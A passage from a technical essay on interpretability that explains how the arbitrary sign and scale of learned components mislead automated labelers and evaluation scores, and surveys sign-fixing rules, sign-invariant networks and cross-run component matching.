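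Some explainers rely on the positive list. One label on Neuronpedia accidentally includes the explainer's reasoning about how to fit the label to a list of "TOP_POSITIVE_LOGITS". An explainer given only the positive list for the days-of-the-week component would not be shown "morning".

Ranking by absolute value would bring the right excerpts to the top, but it could lead to a different mistake. The explainer would now see activations of −6, −5 and −4 on the days of the week, and "morning" on a list of negative logits. These minus signs cancel in the model, so the feature promotes "morning" after a day of the week, but the explainer could take them together as strong evidence that the feature suppresses it.

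### When a component really does suppress something

Most labels are based on when a component is active. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) note in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that such interpretations are initially independent of the component's influence on the model's behavior. "Suppresses" is a claim about that influence, so activations alone can't support it.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), an early audit, tested the 0.6% of GPT-4's neuron descriptions that GPT-4 itself had scored highest. As predictions of when the neurons activate, the descriptions had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. That means 36% of the predicted activations didn't occur, and the descriptions missed half of the real ones. When the researchers intervened on the neurons, they found no evidence that the neurons had a causal role in the model's use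 of the described concepts.

Two measurements can establish suppression. The first is the sign of the component's contribution to a named logit, as in the "Paris" example. It is best to compare the logit with that of a rival token, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the model's predictions unchanged. If a component lowers the "morning" logit by 1 and the "evening" logit by 2, then "morning" becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to "evening". For a token t and a rival s with unembedding directions e_t and e_s, the number to check is

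a × w · (e_t − e_s)

A negative result means that the component directly favors s over t. Flipping or rescaling the component doesn't change the result.

The second measurement is ablation. If removing the component raises a token's logit relative to those of competing tokens, the component was suppressing the token on that input. Ablation also captures effects that pass through later layers, so the two measurements can disagree. For example, a component might directly raise the logit for "morning" slightly but also activate a later neuron that lowers it much more.

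Writers can easily reverse the sign when they report an ablation. In *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream*, a LessWrong post from July 2024, David Udell drew graphs of sparse autoencoder latents with the affected tokens in blue and red boxes. The key originally described these as the tokens most promoted and most suppressed "by ablating that dimension". A reader asked whether this was backwards, since the names of the graphs implied that the latents themselves promoted the blue tokens. Udell agreed that the wording was poor and changed it to "by that dimension". The colors were already right, because the plot had reversed the sign of the ablation effects, but anyone who took the original key literally would have misread the direction of every latent's effect.

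Some components pass these tests. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites three earlier studies that found "negative mover heads", attention heads that lower the logits of the tokens they attend to. Arbitrary signs can't produce this finding, because a head's attention weights are never negative and the product of its value and output matrices is fixed. The OLMo neuron that usually lowers the "again" logit is another example, though it raises that logit in some contexts.

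Zhou and colleagues asked whether suppression also explains how models handle the word "not". Given "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a model could promote animals in general and then suppress amphibians, or it could construct a representation of "not an amphibian" that promotes suitable answers, such as mammals. They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with 648 pairs of prompts, made from 162 questions in four templates. The prompts in each pair differed only by a negation.

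Llama gave the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one on 95.2% of the positive prompts but only 50.5% of the negated ones. Yet negation moved the difference between the two logits in the right direction in 97.4% of pairs. Some attention heads in later layers promoted the answer to the positive question even when the prompt was negated. When Zhou and colleagues stopped these layers' heads from gathering information from the rest of the prompt, Llama's accuracy on negated prompts rose to 67.8%.

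A similar ablation around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy, so the heads there seem to do much of the useful work. To see what that work was, Zhou and colleagues multiplied the attention layers' outputs by the unembedding matrix and examined the ten tokens that each layer promoted most and the ten it suppressed most. These outputs are contributions rather than write directions, so their signs can be trusted. A language model judged whether the tokens were related to the concept:

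| Evidence in at least one of layers 10 to 18 | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Promotes tokens related to "not Y" | over 80% |
| Suppresses tokens related to "Y" | over 30% |

The layers promoted "solid" for "not gas", for example, and suppressed "Europeans" and "european" for "Europe". Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models use both mechanisms and that construction is more important.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because "not a gas" covers more words than "gas" and so offers more chances of a match. Some matches will also be coincidences, since each example has up to 90 tokens. The ablations don't show how much of a head's effect comes from promotion and how much from suppression, because disabling the head removes both. But a smaller check with sparse autoencoders on Llama supports the same conclusion. Among the latents that most favored the negated answer, the tokens they promoted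 were often related to the concept, while the tokens they suppressed were mostly uninterpretable. Zhou and colleagues found 13 interpretable latents of this kind, across eight of the roughly 20 prompts they inspected by hand.

This is some reason for an explainer to hesitate before writing "suppresses". A list of strongly negative logits may well have no theme, as on the Neuronpedia page. But some features are exceptions. *Not all features are created equal*, a LessWrong post on labeling, has a separate category for features that are easiest to identify from the logits they push down.

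### How VPD's subcomponents get their labels

Bushnaq and colleagues labeled the 10,000 subcomponents that fire most often, about as many as stayed in use after training. A subcomponent "fires" on a token if its causal importance there is above 0.1. For each subcomponent, they drew up to 30 firing examples at random, each containing the firing token and up to 20 tokens on either side.

This avoids the problem with ranking. If the days-of-the-week component were a VPD subcomponent, its examples would be days of the week whatever its sign after training, and the noise, which has no causal importance, would be filtered out.

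The labels come from Gemini 3.1 Pro, at its medium reasoning setting. Its prompt contains:

- a short description of VPD
- the subcomponent's weight matrix, layer and firing frequency
- tables of the tokens on which it tends to fire and of the tokens the model tends to predict there
- the 30 examples, with the causal importance and the subcomponent activation printed beside every firing token

Bushnaq and colleagues ask the labeler for an eight-word label and a short summary of the reasoning. They tell it to give causal importance much more weight than activation, and to treat tokens with a large activation but low importance as background. They also explain why the activation's sign is arbitrary, and add that clusters of positive and negative activations within one subcomponent may correspond to two different roles.

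The note addresses the right problem, but it is hard to say how much it helps, because Bushnaq and colleagues don't compare labels written with and without it or report an error rate. A fairly easy direct test would be to reverse the sign of every activation in the prompt, leave everything else unchanged, and ask for a new label. If the note works, the meaning of the labels should change no more often than it does when the labeler sees the same prompt twice.

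Even a labeler who follows the note perfectly has little evidence about what a subcomponent does. The table of predicted tokens comes from the whole model's predictions, and the subcomponent is only one contributor to them. Suppose a subcomponent lowers the probability of "again" from 60% to 30% wherever it fires. "Again" will still be near the top of the table, so the labeler may write that the subcomponent predicts "again" when it suppresses it. To avoid this mistake, the labeler would need an ablation result or the subcomponent's contribution to the logit, and the prompt includes neither. Likewise, someone had to check the sign of V · x directly for the emoticon edit.

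Subcomponents with two roles, one for each sign, are also hard to label. If one role accounts for 10% of firings, a random sample of 30 will miss it only about 4% of the time. If it accounts for 2%, the sample will miss it 55% of the time, and the labeler will have no evidence that the other sign has a different meaning. When both roles do appear, a single eight-word label has to cover them.

Bushnaq and colleagues mention one labeling failure themselves, though it is unrelated to sign. Two query subcomponents in the second layer tend to fire just after the first token of a text, but their labels seem to omit this. The clue was probably in the prompt, because examples near the start of a text have almost nothing before the firing token. A labeler may therefore fail to use information that its prompt contains.

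### Polarity in other pipelines

Choi and colleagues, at the research group Transluce, described both signs of each neuron's activation, so they didn't have to decide which was the "real" one. They labeled all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model whose gated neurons can have positive or negative activations. For each neuron, they collected the excerpts with the most positive activations and those with the most negative, and wrote a separate description of each set.

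One neuron, which Choi and colleagues call the "West/East coast" neuron, had its lowest values on texts about Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest, and its highest on texts that mentioned the eastern Sierra or the east coast. Reversing the neuron's arbitrary sign would only swap the two descriptions, but a pipeline that looked only at the highest signed values would find just one of them.

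Choi and colleagues also stopped printing activation values. The list of tokens and numbers seemed hard for a language model to follow, so they put double braces around the most active tokens instead. This produced better descriptions by their measure and keeps arbitrary signs and scales out of the prompt, but the explainer can't tell a strong activation from a weak one. They adjust the cutoff so that at least three tokens are always highlighted. For the days-of-the-week component, the positive side's highlights would therefore be as prominent as the negative side's, even though its peak is 1 instead of 6. Printing the peak of each side would be an easy fix.

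Several newer tools produce more than one description per component. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) groups the inputs that activate a feature into clusters and describes each cluster. *NeuronScope* (2026) does something similar using several language model agents, and splits one neuron into a cluster about causation and another about prepositions. Clustering could also separate the two sides of a signed component, but only if the inputs include examples with strongly negative activations as well as strongly positive ones.

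*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) tests labels on "negative sentences", which resemble a feature's activating examples but don't activate it. A label that also fits these sentences is too broad. Here "negative" means not activating, which for a sparse autoencoder latent is a coefficient of zero. If someone applied the same test to a signed component and counted every coefficient at or below zero as not activating, "Monday" at −6 would become a negative sentence, and the correct label would seem wrong.

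A different approach is to describe the whole activation vector instead of one component at a time. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from those words. This procedure doesn't use components, so there is no component sign to misread. But the description doesn't show what any part of the network did to produce the activation, which a weight decomposition is supposed to help explain.

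### Whether scoring catches the mistake

Wrong labels would do less harm if the scoring step exposed them. The following table applies four common scores to the correct label, "days of the week", assuming that the language model doing the scoring makes no mistakes. The first column of numbers is for the component as described above, and the second is for its flipped twin:

| Score | Days at −6, −5 and −4 | Days at +6, +5 and +4 |
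|---|---|---|
| Correlation with simulated activations | −0.96 | +0.96 |
| Detection, counting values above zero as active | 0.5 | 1 |
| FADE Clarity | 1 | 1 |
| FADE Purity | 0.22 | 1 |

In the simulation method that Bills and colleagues used, a language model predicts the activation on each token from the label, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. For "Monday", "Tuesday", "Friday" and "of", a perfect simulator given the correct label would predict 10, 10, 10 and 0. The real values are −6, −5, −4 and +1, so the correlation is −0.96. A label that described the noise would produce predictions of 0, 0, 0 and 10, and would score +0.96. So would "suppresses days of the week", if the simulator took it to mean low values on those days. The score is sensitive to the sign, but here it is higher for the two wrong labels than for the right one.

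Using absolute values raises the correct label's score to +0.93, but it treats the positive and negative sides as the same. Scoring each side separately, as Choi and colleagues do, avoids both problems.

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers now often use simpler yes-or-no tests. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes two of them. In detection, the judge decides whether any token in an excerpt activates the latent. In fuzzing, it decides whether one highlighted token does. EleutherAI, the research group that developed both tests, draws the activating examples from all levels of activation and mixes them with random examples that don't activate the latent. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* score averages how often the judge is right about active tokens and how often it is right about inactive ones.

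If "active" means above zero, all the active examples for the days-of-the-week component are noise. A judge with the correct label gets all of them wrong and nearly all the random examples right, so the score is about (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, the same as guessing. Defining "active" by absolute value or causal importance fixes this, but then neither test can catch a label that wrongly includes "suppresses", because a judge would pick the same excerpts for "days of the week" and "suppresses days of the week".

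Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate their subcomponents with intruder detection. A judge sees four inputs on which a subcomponent fires and one on which it doesn't, and tries to pick out the one that doesn't belong. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Ignoring causal importances below 0.1 greatly improved VPD's results, bringing them roughly level with those of transcoders trained layer by layer. The test depends on causal importance and uses no labels, so neither flipping a subcomponent's sign nor mislabeling it can affect the result. The judge's task does get harder when a subcomponent has mixed roles. If it has two equally common roles, four random firing examples will all show the same one only an eighth of the time.

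Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, criticize activation-based tests for ignoring concepts that a neuron encodes with negative values. They combine four scores. Clarity measures how well a component separates texts that a language model wrote to fit the label from ordinary texts:

Clarity = |2p − 1|

Here p is the probability that a random text of the first kind has a higher activation than a random text of the second. If the days of the week always score lower than everything else, p is 0 and Clarity is |−1| = 1. After a sign flip, p is 1 and Clarity is still 1. Responsiveness uses the same formula on natural texts, which the judge rates as expressing the concept clearly, partly or not at all. Puri and colleagues discard the "partly" ratings, which are the hardest to get right. The cheaper GPT-4o mini agreed with only 44.8% of GPT-4o's "partly" ratings, compared with 79.3% of its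 "clearly" ratings and 93.4% of its "not at all" ratings.

Purity measures whether the highest activations belong to the concept alone. It is the average precision when the texts are in order from the highest activation to the lowest. Suppose there are ten texts, three about days of the week and seven about other things. With negative coefficients, the three come in eighth, ninth and tenth place:

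(1/8 + 2/9 + 3/10) / 3 ≈ 0.22

When the coefficients are positive, the examples containing the concept rank first and Purity is 1. High Clarity and Responsiveness with low Purity can therefore mean that the component has its sign reversed. This pattern can also mean that the component responds to several concepts, which is how Puri and colleagues usually interpret low Purity. Recomputing Purity with the signs reversed would distinguish the two cases.

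Puri and colleagues tested 1,000 randomly chosen neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using descriptions that Choi and colleagues published. Many had low Purity despite high simulation scores. The best 10% by simulation were only slightly better than the rest on Clarity and Responsiveness, and worse on Purity. These results are a good reason not to rely on simulation alone, but they don't show how many of the failures involve a wrong sign.

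The fourth score, Faithfulness, is the only one of the four that measures an effect on the output. Puri and colleagues multiply a neuron's activation by various factors, including negative ones, and have a language model judge how often the concept then appears in the text. This is a sensible way to intervene, because multiplying an activation by −2 means the same thing whichever sign training chose. Writing R₀ for the share of outputs with the concept when the activation is zero, and R for the highest share at any factor, the score is

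(R − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

or zero if no factor increases the share. Suppose the concept appears in 10% of outputs when the activation is zero. For a neuron that promotes the concept, a factor of +5 might raise this to 40%, for a score of 0.3/0.9 ≈ 0.33. For a neuron that suppresses it, a factor of −5 might do the same, and the score would again be 0.33. Faithfulness can confirm that a neuron affects a concept, but taking the best factor discards the direction of the effect. The separate results for each factor would preserve it.

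Human experts scored lower than automated explainers in two comparisons. In the one by Choi and colleagues, automated descriptions averaged 0.61 on simulation and a human expert's averaged 0.55, even though the expert could revise descriptions to improve the score. *Automating interpretability with agents*, a LessWrong post, reports that human experts with all of Neuronpedia's tools scored below both an AI agent and Delphi, EleutherAI's labeling software. Simulation, detection and fuzzing all test predictions of when a component activates, so working out the component's effect on the output would not raise an expert's score.

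A steering test could show that a label wrongly uses "suppresses" if the researcher predicted the direction of the effect in advance. But Ronge and colleagues, who reproduced some of Anthropic's steering results with public autoencoders for Llama 3.1, found that the effects were fragile and varied with the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context. A failed test therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the label has the wrong sign. Ablating the component on a natural input is a more direct test. One could give a judge the label, an input and a pair of tokens, and ask which token would become more likely if the component were removed. A judge who guessed would be right half the time, and a judge who relied on a label with the wrong sign should do worse.

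## Conventions for fixing sign and scale

Explainers make fewer of these mistakes if a known rule has already set each component's sign and scale. Such a rule, which mathematicians call a canonicalization, picks one version of a component from all the equivalent ones.

Scale is easier to fix than sign. A unit-norm decoder gives every write direction length 1, so the size of a coefficient equals the length of its contribution. ICA instead gives every coefficient variance 1, which shows how unusual a value is for its component, but not which of two components contributes more.

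Sign rules, which always have to flip the read direction r and the write direction w together, are harder to get right.

### Rules for choosing a sign

The most common rule makes the entry with the largest absolute value positive. scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, does this with a function called svd_flip, which Kossaifi, Hashemizadeh and Meyer borrowed for another library, TensorLy. The function checks either the left or the right singular vector, as the user chooses, and flips both if the largest entry by absolute value in the checked vector is negative. If each row of the data matrix is one input, the left vector u holds the component's coefficients on the inputs, up to scale, and the right vector v holds its direction. The sign then depends on the single most extreme input if the user checks u, or on a single coordinate if the user checks v. A variant in Dask, another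 Python library, puts all the vectors on the same side of an arbitrary dividing plane.

These rules make results reproducible, which is useful because software often isn't. Bro, Acar and Kolda (2007), in *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition*, ran two standard MATLAB functions on the same 4 × 4 matrix and got opposite signs for three of the four components. But they consider the largest-entry rule ad hoc, because it doesn't help anyone interpret the data. They would rather have a singular vector point the same way as most of the data it represents. For the right vector v and data rows x₁, x₂, and so on, they compute

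S = sign(v · x₁)(v · x₁)² + sign(v · x₂)(v · x₂)² + …

and flip v if S is negative. They do the same for the left vector u, using the columns of the data. If the two results disagree, the one with the larger absolute value determines the sign of both vectors. The squares mean that a few long data vectors can outweigh many short ones, so the rule doesn't always follow the majority. It also becomes arbitrary when both scores are close to zero.

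The skewness rule, which Yamagiwa and colleagues used for ICA, subtracts the mean from each component's coefficients and chooses the sign that makes the average of their cubes positive. It suits components that are near zero on most inputs and large on a few, because the large coefficients usually become positive. It fails for symmetric distributions, where the average is zero, and one extreme input can decide the sign because cubing magnifies large values.

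The mean coefficient on causally important inputs, which Bushnaq and colleagues use for VPD, can also set the sign. This is reliable only if those coefficients are mostly on one side of zero. Suppose a component has two roles, with a coefficient of +4 on 60% of its important tokens and −5 on the other 40%. The true mean is +0.4, but a sample of 30 tokens will have a negative mean about 29% of the time.

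Of these anchors, only labeled examples give the sign a meaning chosen in advance. Zou and colleagues used them to orient their reading vectors. They are practical for a few directions but not for 10,000 subcomponents.

### Four rules on one dataset

Bro and colleagues reprint a table from *Time* magazine that lists liquor, wine and beer consumption, life expectancy, and heart disease rate for ten countries. When the averages were not subtracted, MATLAB returned a first right singular vector with all negative entries, although every number in the table is positive. Both their rule and the largest-entry rule flip the vector's sign to make them positive.

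The rules start to give different signs once the averages are subtracted. The first principal component is mostly heart disease, and the four rules below all give it the same sign. The second is mostly beer, with entries of 0.955 for beer, −0.268 for wine, −0.121 for heart disease and close to zero for the rest. With these signs, the Czech Republic has the highest coefficient (57.9) and Russia the lowest (−70.8).

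| Rule | What decides | Sign of the beer entry |
|---|---|---|
| Largest entry of the direction | beer, 0.955 | positive |
| Largest coefficient | Russia, −70.8 | negative |
| Bro and colleagues | +10,900 from the columns, −2,200 from the rows | positive |
| Skewness | −0.43 | negative |

An explainer who read only the top of the list would describe the component as heavy beer drinking under two of the rules and as light beer drinking under the other two. Six of the ten countries have positive coefficients, but Russia's negative coefficient is large enough to make the score from the rows negative.

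The first two rules in the table are the two settings of svd_flip. In version 1.5, scikit-learn switched its PCA from checking the transformed data to checking the component's own entries, so that all its solvers would give the same signs. Under these rules, the update would have reversed the beer component and made any saved label that mentioned "high values" wrong. An answer on MathWorks' *How does the svd function determine or fix the phase* recommends applying one's own sign rule to the software's output to keep the signs the same over time. Saving the vectors together with the labels is also worthwhile.

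### When a tiny change reverses the sign

The four data points (10.1, −10), (−10.1, 10), (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have a first principal direction of about (0.711, −0.704). The largest-entry rule keeps this sign because the entry with the larger absolute value is positive. If the first two points change slightly, to (10, −10.1) and (−10, 10.1), the principal axis turns by only 0.6 degrees, to (0.704, −0.711), but the entry with the larger absolute value is now negative. The rule therefore returns (−0.704, 0.711), and the coefficient of the first point jumps from 14.2 to −14.2.

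The skewness rule can't choose a sign, because these data are symmetric and their skewness is zero. The sign given by the rule of Bro and colleagues jumps too, because the score from the rows is zero and the sign then depends on the entries of the direction, which are nearly tied.

When a vector has many entries, its largest positive and largest negative entries are often close in magnitude. The residual stream in the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has 768 dimensions, and for a random direction of that size the two are within 5% of each other about a quarter of the time. The largest-entry rule also depends on the choice of coordinates, so rotating the residual stream can reverse a component's sign even though the network still computes the same function.

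When an earlier version of the component exists, a researcher can avoid the jump by choosing the sign that gives a positive dot product with that version. In the example, this gives (0.704, −0.711), which is almost identical to the original direction. Bro and colleagues made this kind of comparison between components of face images computed from random samples of 200 out of 265 pictures. Without a sign rule, some components turned into photographic negatives from one run to the next, but their rule kept the components looking the same each time.

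### Why every rule has a jump

A better rule can move the jump, but no rule can remove it. Suppose a rule y picks either v or −v for every direction v of length 1 in a plane. It has to give the same answer for both, so y(−v) = y(v). Write its choice as

y(v) = s(v)v

where s(v) is 1 or −1. If small changes in v only ever cause small changes in y(v), then s(v) can never switch between 1 and −1, because a switch would reverse y(v) all at once. Now rotate v gradually through half a turn, until it becomes −v. Since s has stayed the same the whole way,

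y(−v) = s(v)(−v) = −y(v)

But y(−v) must equal y(v), so no such rule exists. The same is true in any higher dimension, because one can rotate v to −v within a plane. In one dimension, one cannot get from 1 to −1 without passing through zero, so taking the absolute value works.

Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) use topology to prove that no continuous rule can choose between v and −v for every direction, in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*. Treating v and −v as the same point turns the circle of directions into a new circle, and one trip around the original goes around the new one twice. A continuous rule would have to turn one trip around the new circle into a closed loop on the original. This is impossible because every closed loop on the original goes around the new circle an even number of times. They prove similar results for rotations and for reordering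 a set of points.

The theorem rules out a sign rule that is continuous for every direction, but a rule can still be reliable for directions far from where it jumps. Aligning a component with a reference, for example, becomes unstable only when the two are nearly perpendicular. Researchers can report how close each component is to a tie, such as by giving the difference in magnitude between its largest positive and largest negative entries, so that others know which signs to distrust.

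Dym and colleagues also study frames, which assign each input a set of transformations and average a function's output over all of them instead of choosing one. They show that for a finite group of transformations, under mild conditions, an ordinary frame preserves continuity only if it includes the whole group. For the sign of one vector, that means averaging f(v) and f(−v) equally.

Their alternative is a weighted frame, in which the weights change gradually with the input. For signs, one could use

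½(1 + v₁)f(v) + ½(1 − v₁)f(−v)

where v₁ is the first entry of v. Replacing v with −v swaps the two terms, so the result doesn't change, and there is no point at which it jumps. Weighting saves little here because there are only two signs to average over. It saves much more when the order of points is arbitrary. For ten distinct points in three dimensions, an ordinary frame needs all 3,628,800 orderings, while a weighted frame needs at most 27.

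### Functions that ignore sign

When a neural network rather than a person will use the components, one can build the network to ignore sign. Lim, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Sign and Basis Invariant Networks for Spectral Graph Representation Learning*, do this for eigenvectors that describe graphs, such as molecules. Earlier researchers had flipped signs at random during training and hoped the network would learn that they didn't matter. SignNet, the design by Lim and colleagues, guarantees it by computing

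φ(v) + φ(−v)

for each eigenvector, where φ is an ordinary neural network. Flipping v only swaps the two terms. Nothing useful is lost for a single vector, because every continuous function h that ignores sign has this form (take φ = h/2).

Eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue can also be replaced by any rotation of them. Lim and colleagues found such ties in 64% of the molecules in a standard dataset. They make the tied eigenvectors the columns of a matrix V and use VVᵀ, which is the same for every rotation.

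SignNet can lose information when relative signs matter. It treats the sign of each vector as independently arbitrary, which is right for eigenvectors but wrong for the two halves of a component. Take r = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1). On the input (3, 0), this component contributes (0, 3). Replacing w with −w changes the contribution to (0, −3), but a SignNet that received r and w as two separate vectors would give the same output for both components. The remedy is to flip them together,

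φ(r, w) + φ(−r, −w)

or to use the outer product wrᵀ, which has no arbitrary sign.

Relative signs within one vector can also disappear. Lim and colleagues allow φ to be a network that processes each entry separately, and then the result depends only on the entries' absolute values. The result is the same for (2, 3) and (2, −3), although flipping the sign of the whole vector doesn't turn one into the other. If these were a component's coefficients on two sentences, the result would be the same whether the sentences were on the same side of zero or on opposite sides. A φ that processes the whole vector at once avoids this.

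### Matching components between runs

Sign conventions are also a weak basis for comparing training runs, since a near-tie can give the same component opposite signs in two runs. A similarity measure that doesn't depend on the convention is safer.

Suppose two runs find the same 1,000 components, but each component has a random sign. A test that requires a positive cosine similarity will match only about 500 of them. If each flipped component's best remaining match has a cosine of 0.13, roughly what Bushnaq and colleagues found for untrained subcomponents, the average similarity also falls from 1 to (1 + 0.13)/2 ≈ 0.56.

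Taking absolute values fixes the undercount, but taking them separately for the read and write directions can produce false matches. In the table, a match requires both cosines to be above 0.7.

| Component in the second run | Read cosine | Write cosine | Signed | Separate absolute values | Product of cosines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close copy | 0.9 | 0.9 | match | match | 0.81 |
| Close copy with both signs flipped | −0.9 | −0.9 | no match | match | 0.81 |
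| Similar input, opposite effect | 0.9 | −0.9 | no match | match | −0.81 |

The component in the last row lowers the logits that the original raises, so it isn't a copy. The product of the two cosines, which is the cosine similarity of the outer products, gives the right result in all three cases.

Searching for the best read match and the best write match independently causes another kind of overcount. Suppose the first run has a component with read direction r₁ and write direction w₁. The second run has two components, one with r₁ and w₂ and the other with r₂ and w₁, where r₂ is perpendicular to r₁ and w₂ is perpendicular to w₁. Both r₁ and w₁ have a perfect match in the second run, but in different components. The outer product of each of these components has a similarity of 0 with that of the original, which correctly shows that neither does the same thing as the original.

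The product needs a lower threshold than the separate cosines, since 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. But cosines of 1 and 0.49 also give a product of 0.49, so it is best to require that both absolute cosines exceed 0.7 and that their signs agree. Cosines also don't measure size, but comparing the products of the components' lengths, ‖r‖‖w‖, shows whether two components are equally strong, because rescaling doesn't change these products.

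None of this applies to latents with a fixed sign. Two opposed latents can have read and write cosines of −1, giving a product of +1, but they are active on different inputs and aren't copies of each other. Fixed-sign latents should be treated as copies only if both signed cosines are positive.

This difference complicates comparisons between methods. In the appendix to Goodfire's VPD study, transcoders trained layer by layer had an average best-match similarity of 0.81 between seeds, and VPD's read and write vectors had about 0.5. If the cosines are signed, arbitrary signs lower VPD's scores but not the transcoders'. However, VPD's outer products also have low similarity, which suggests that signs explain only part of the gap.

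Components from two different models may have vectors with different numbers of dimensions, so one can't always compare the vectors directly. One can instead run both models on the same text and correlate the components' coefficients, taking the absolute value of the correlation if the signs are arbitrary. This only compares where in the text the components are active, so their effects on the output need a separate check.

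### What to give an explainer

Suppose the days-of-the-week component has a write direction of length 2. The component's mean coefficient on important inputs is negative, so both directions should be flipped. Scaling the write direction to length 1 then doubles every coefficient.

| | As trained | After fixing sign and scale |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on "Monday" | −6 | +12 |
| Coefficient on "of" | +1 | −2 |
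| Write direction · "morning" | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| Contribution to the "morning" logit on "Monday" | +3 | +3 |

The explainer's input should list "Monday" and the other days as positive examples and "of" in a separate list of negative examples, with a note that the component isn't causally important there. The input should also include the last row, because it is the only one that directly shows the component's effect on "morning".

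Each of these steps prevents a different error, but the evidence that they improve descriptions is thin:

| Practice | Error it prevents | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the sign of both directions together | Reading a coefficient or token list backwards | Bro and colleagues found steadier signs across samples, but didn't test descriptions |
| Fold the write direction's length into the coefficient | Mistaking an arbitrary scale for strength | Bushnaq and colleagues do this, but don't compare labels with and without it |
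| List positive and negative examples separately | Missing one side, or describing it as the opposite of the other | Indirect: Wieciech and colleagues' judges called the two sides of most signed latents unrelated |
| Report contributions to named outputs | Writing "suppresses" for a component that promotes | Untested by Bushnaq and colleagues, whose prompt omits contributions |

A label that mentions the sign can become wrong later, even if the sign was fixed before labeling. One of VPD's subcomponents has the label "distinguishes function words (positive) and content words (negative)". If the sign were flipped, "positive" and "negative" would be the wrong way round, so anyone who reuses the label needs the exact vectors it was written for. The label "distinguishes function words from content words" would be true for either sign, and the examples on each side can show which kind of word is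 positive.
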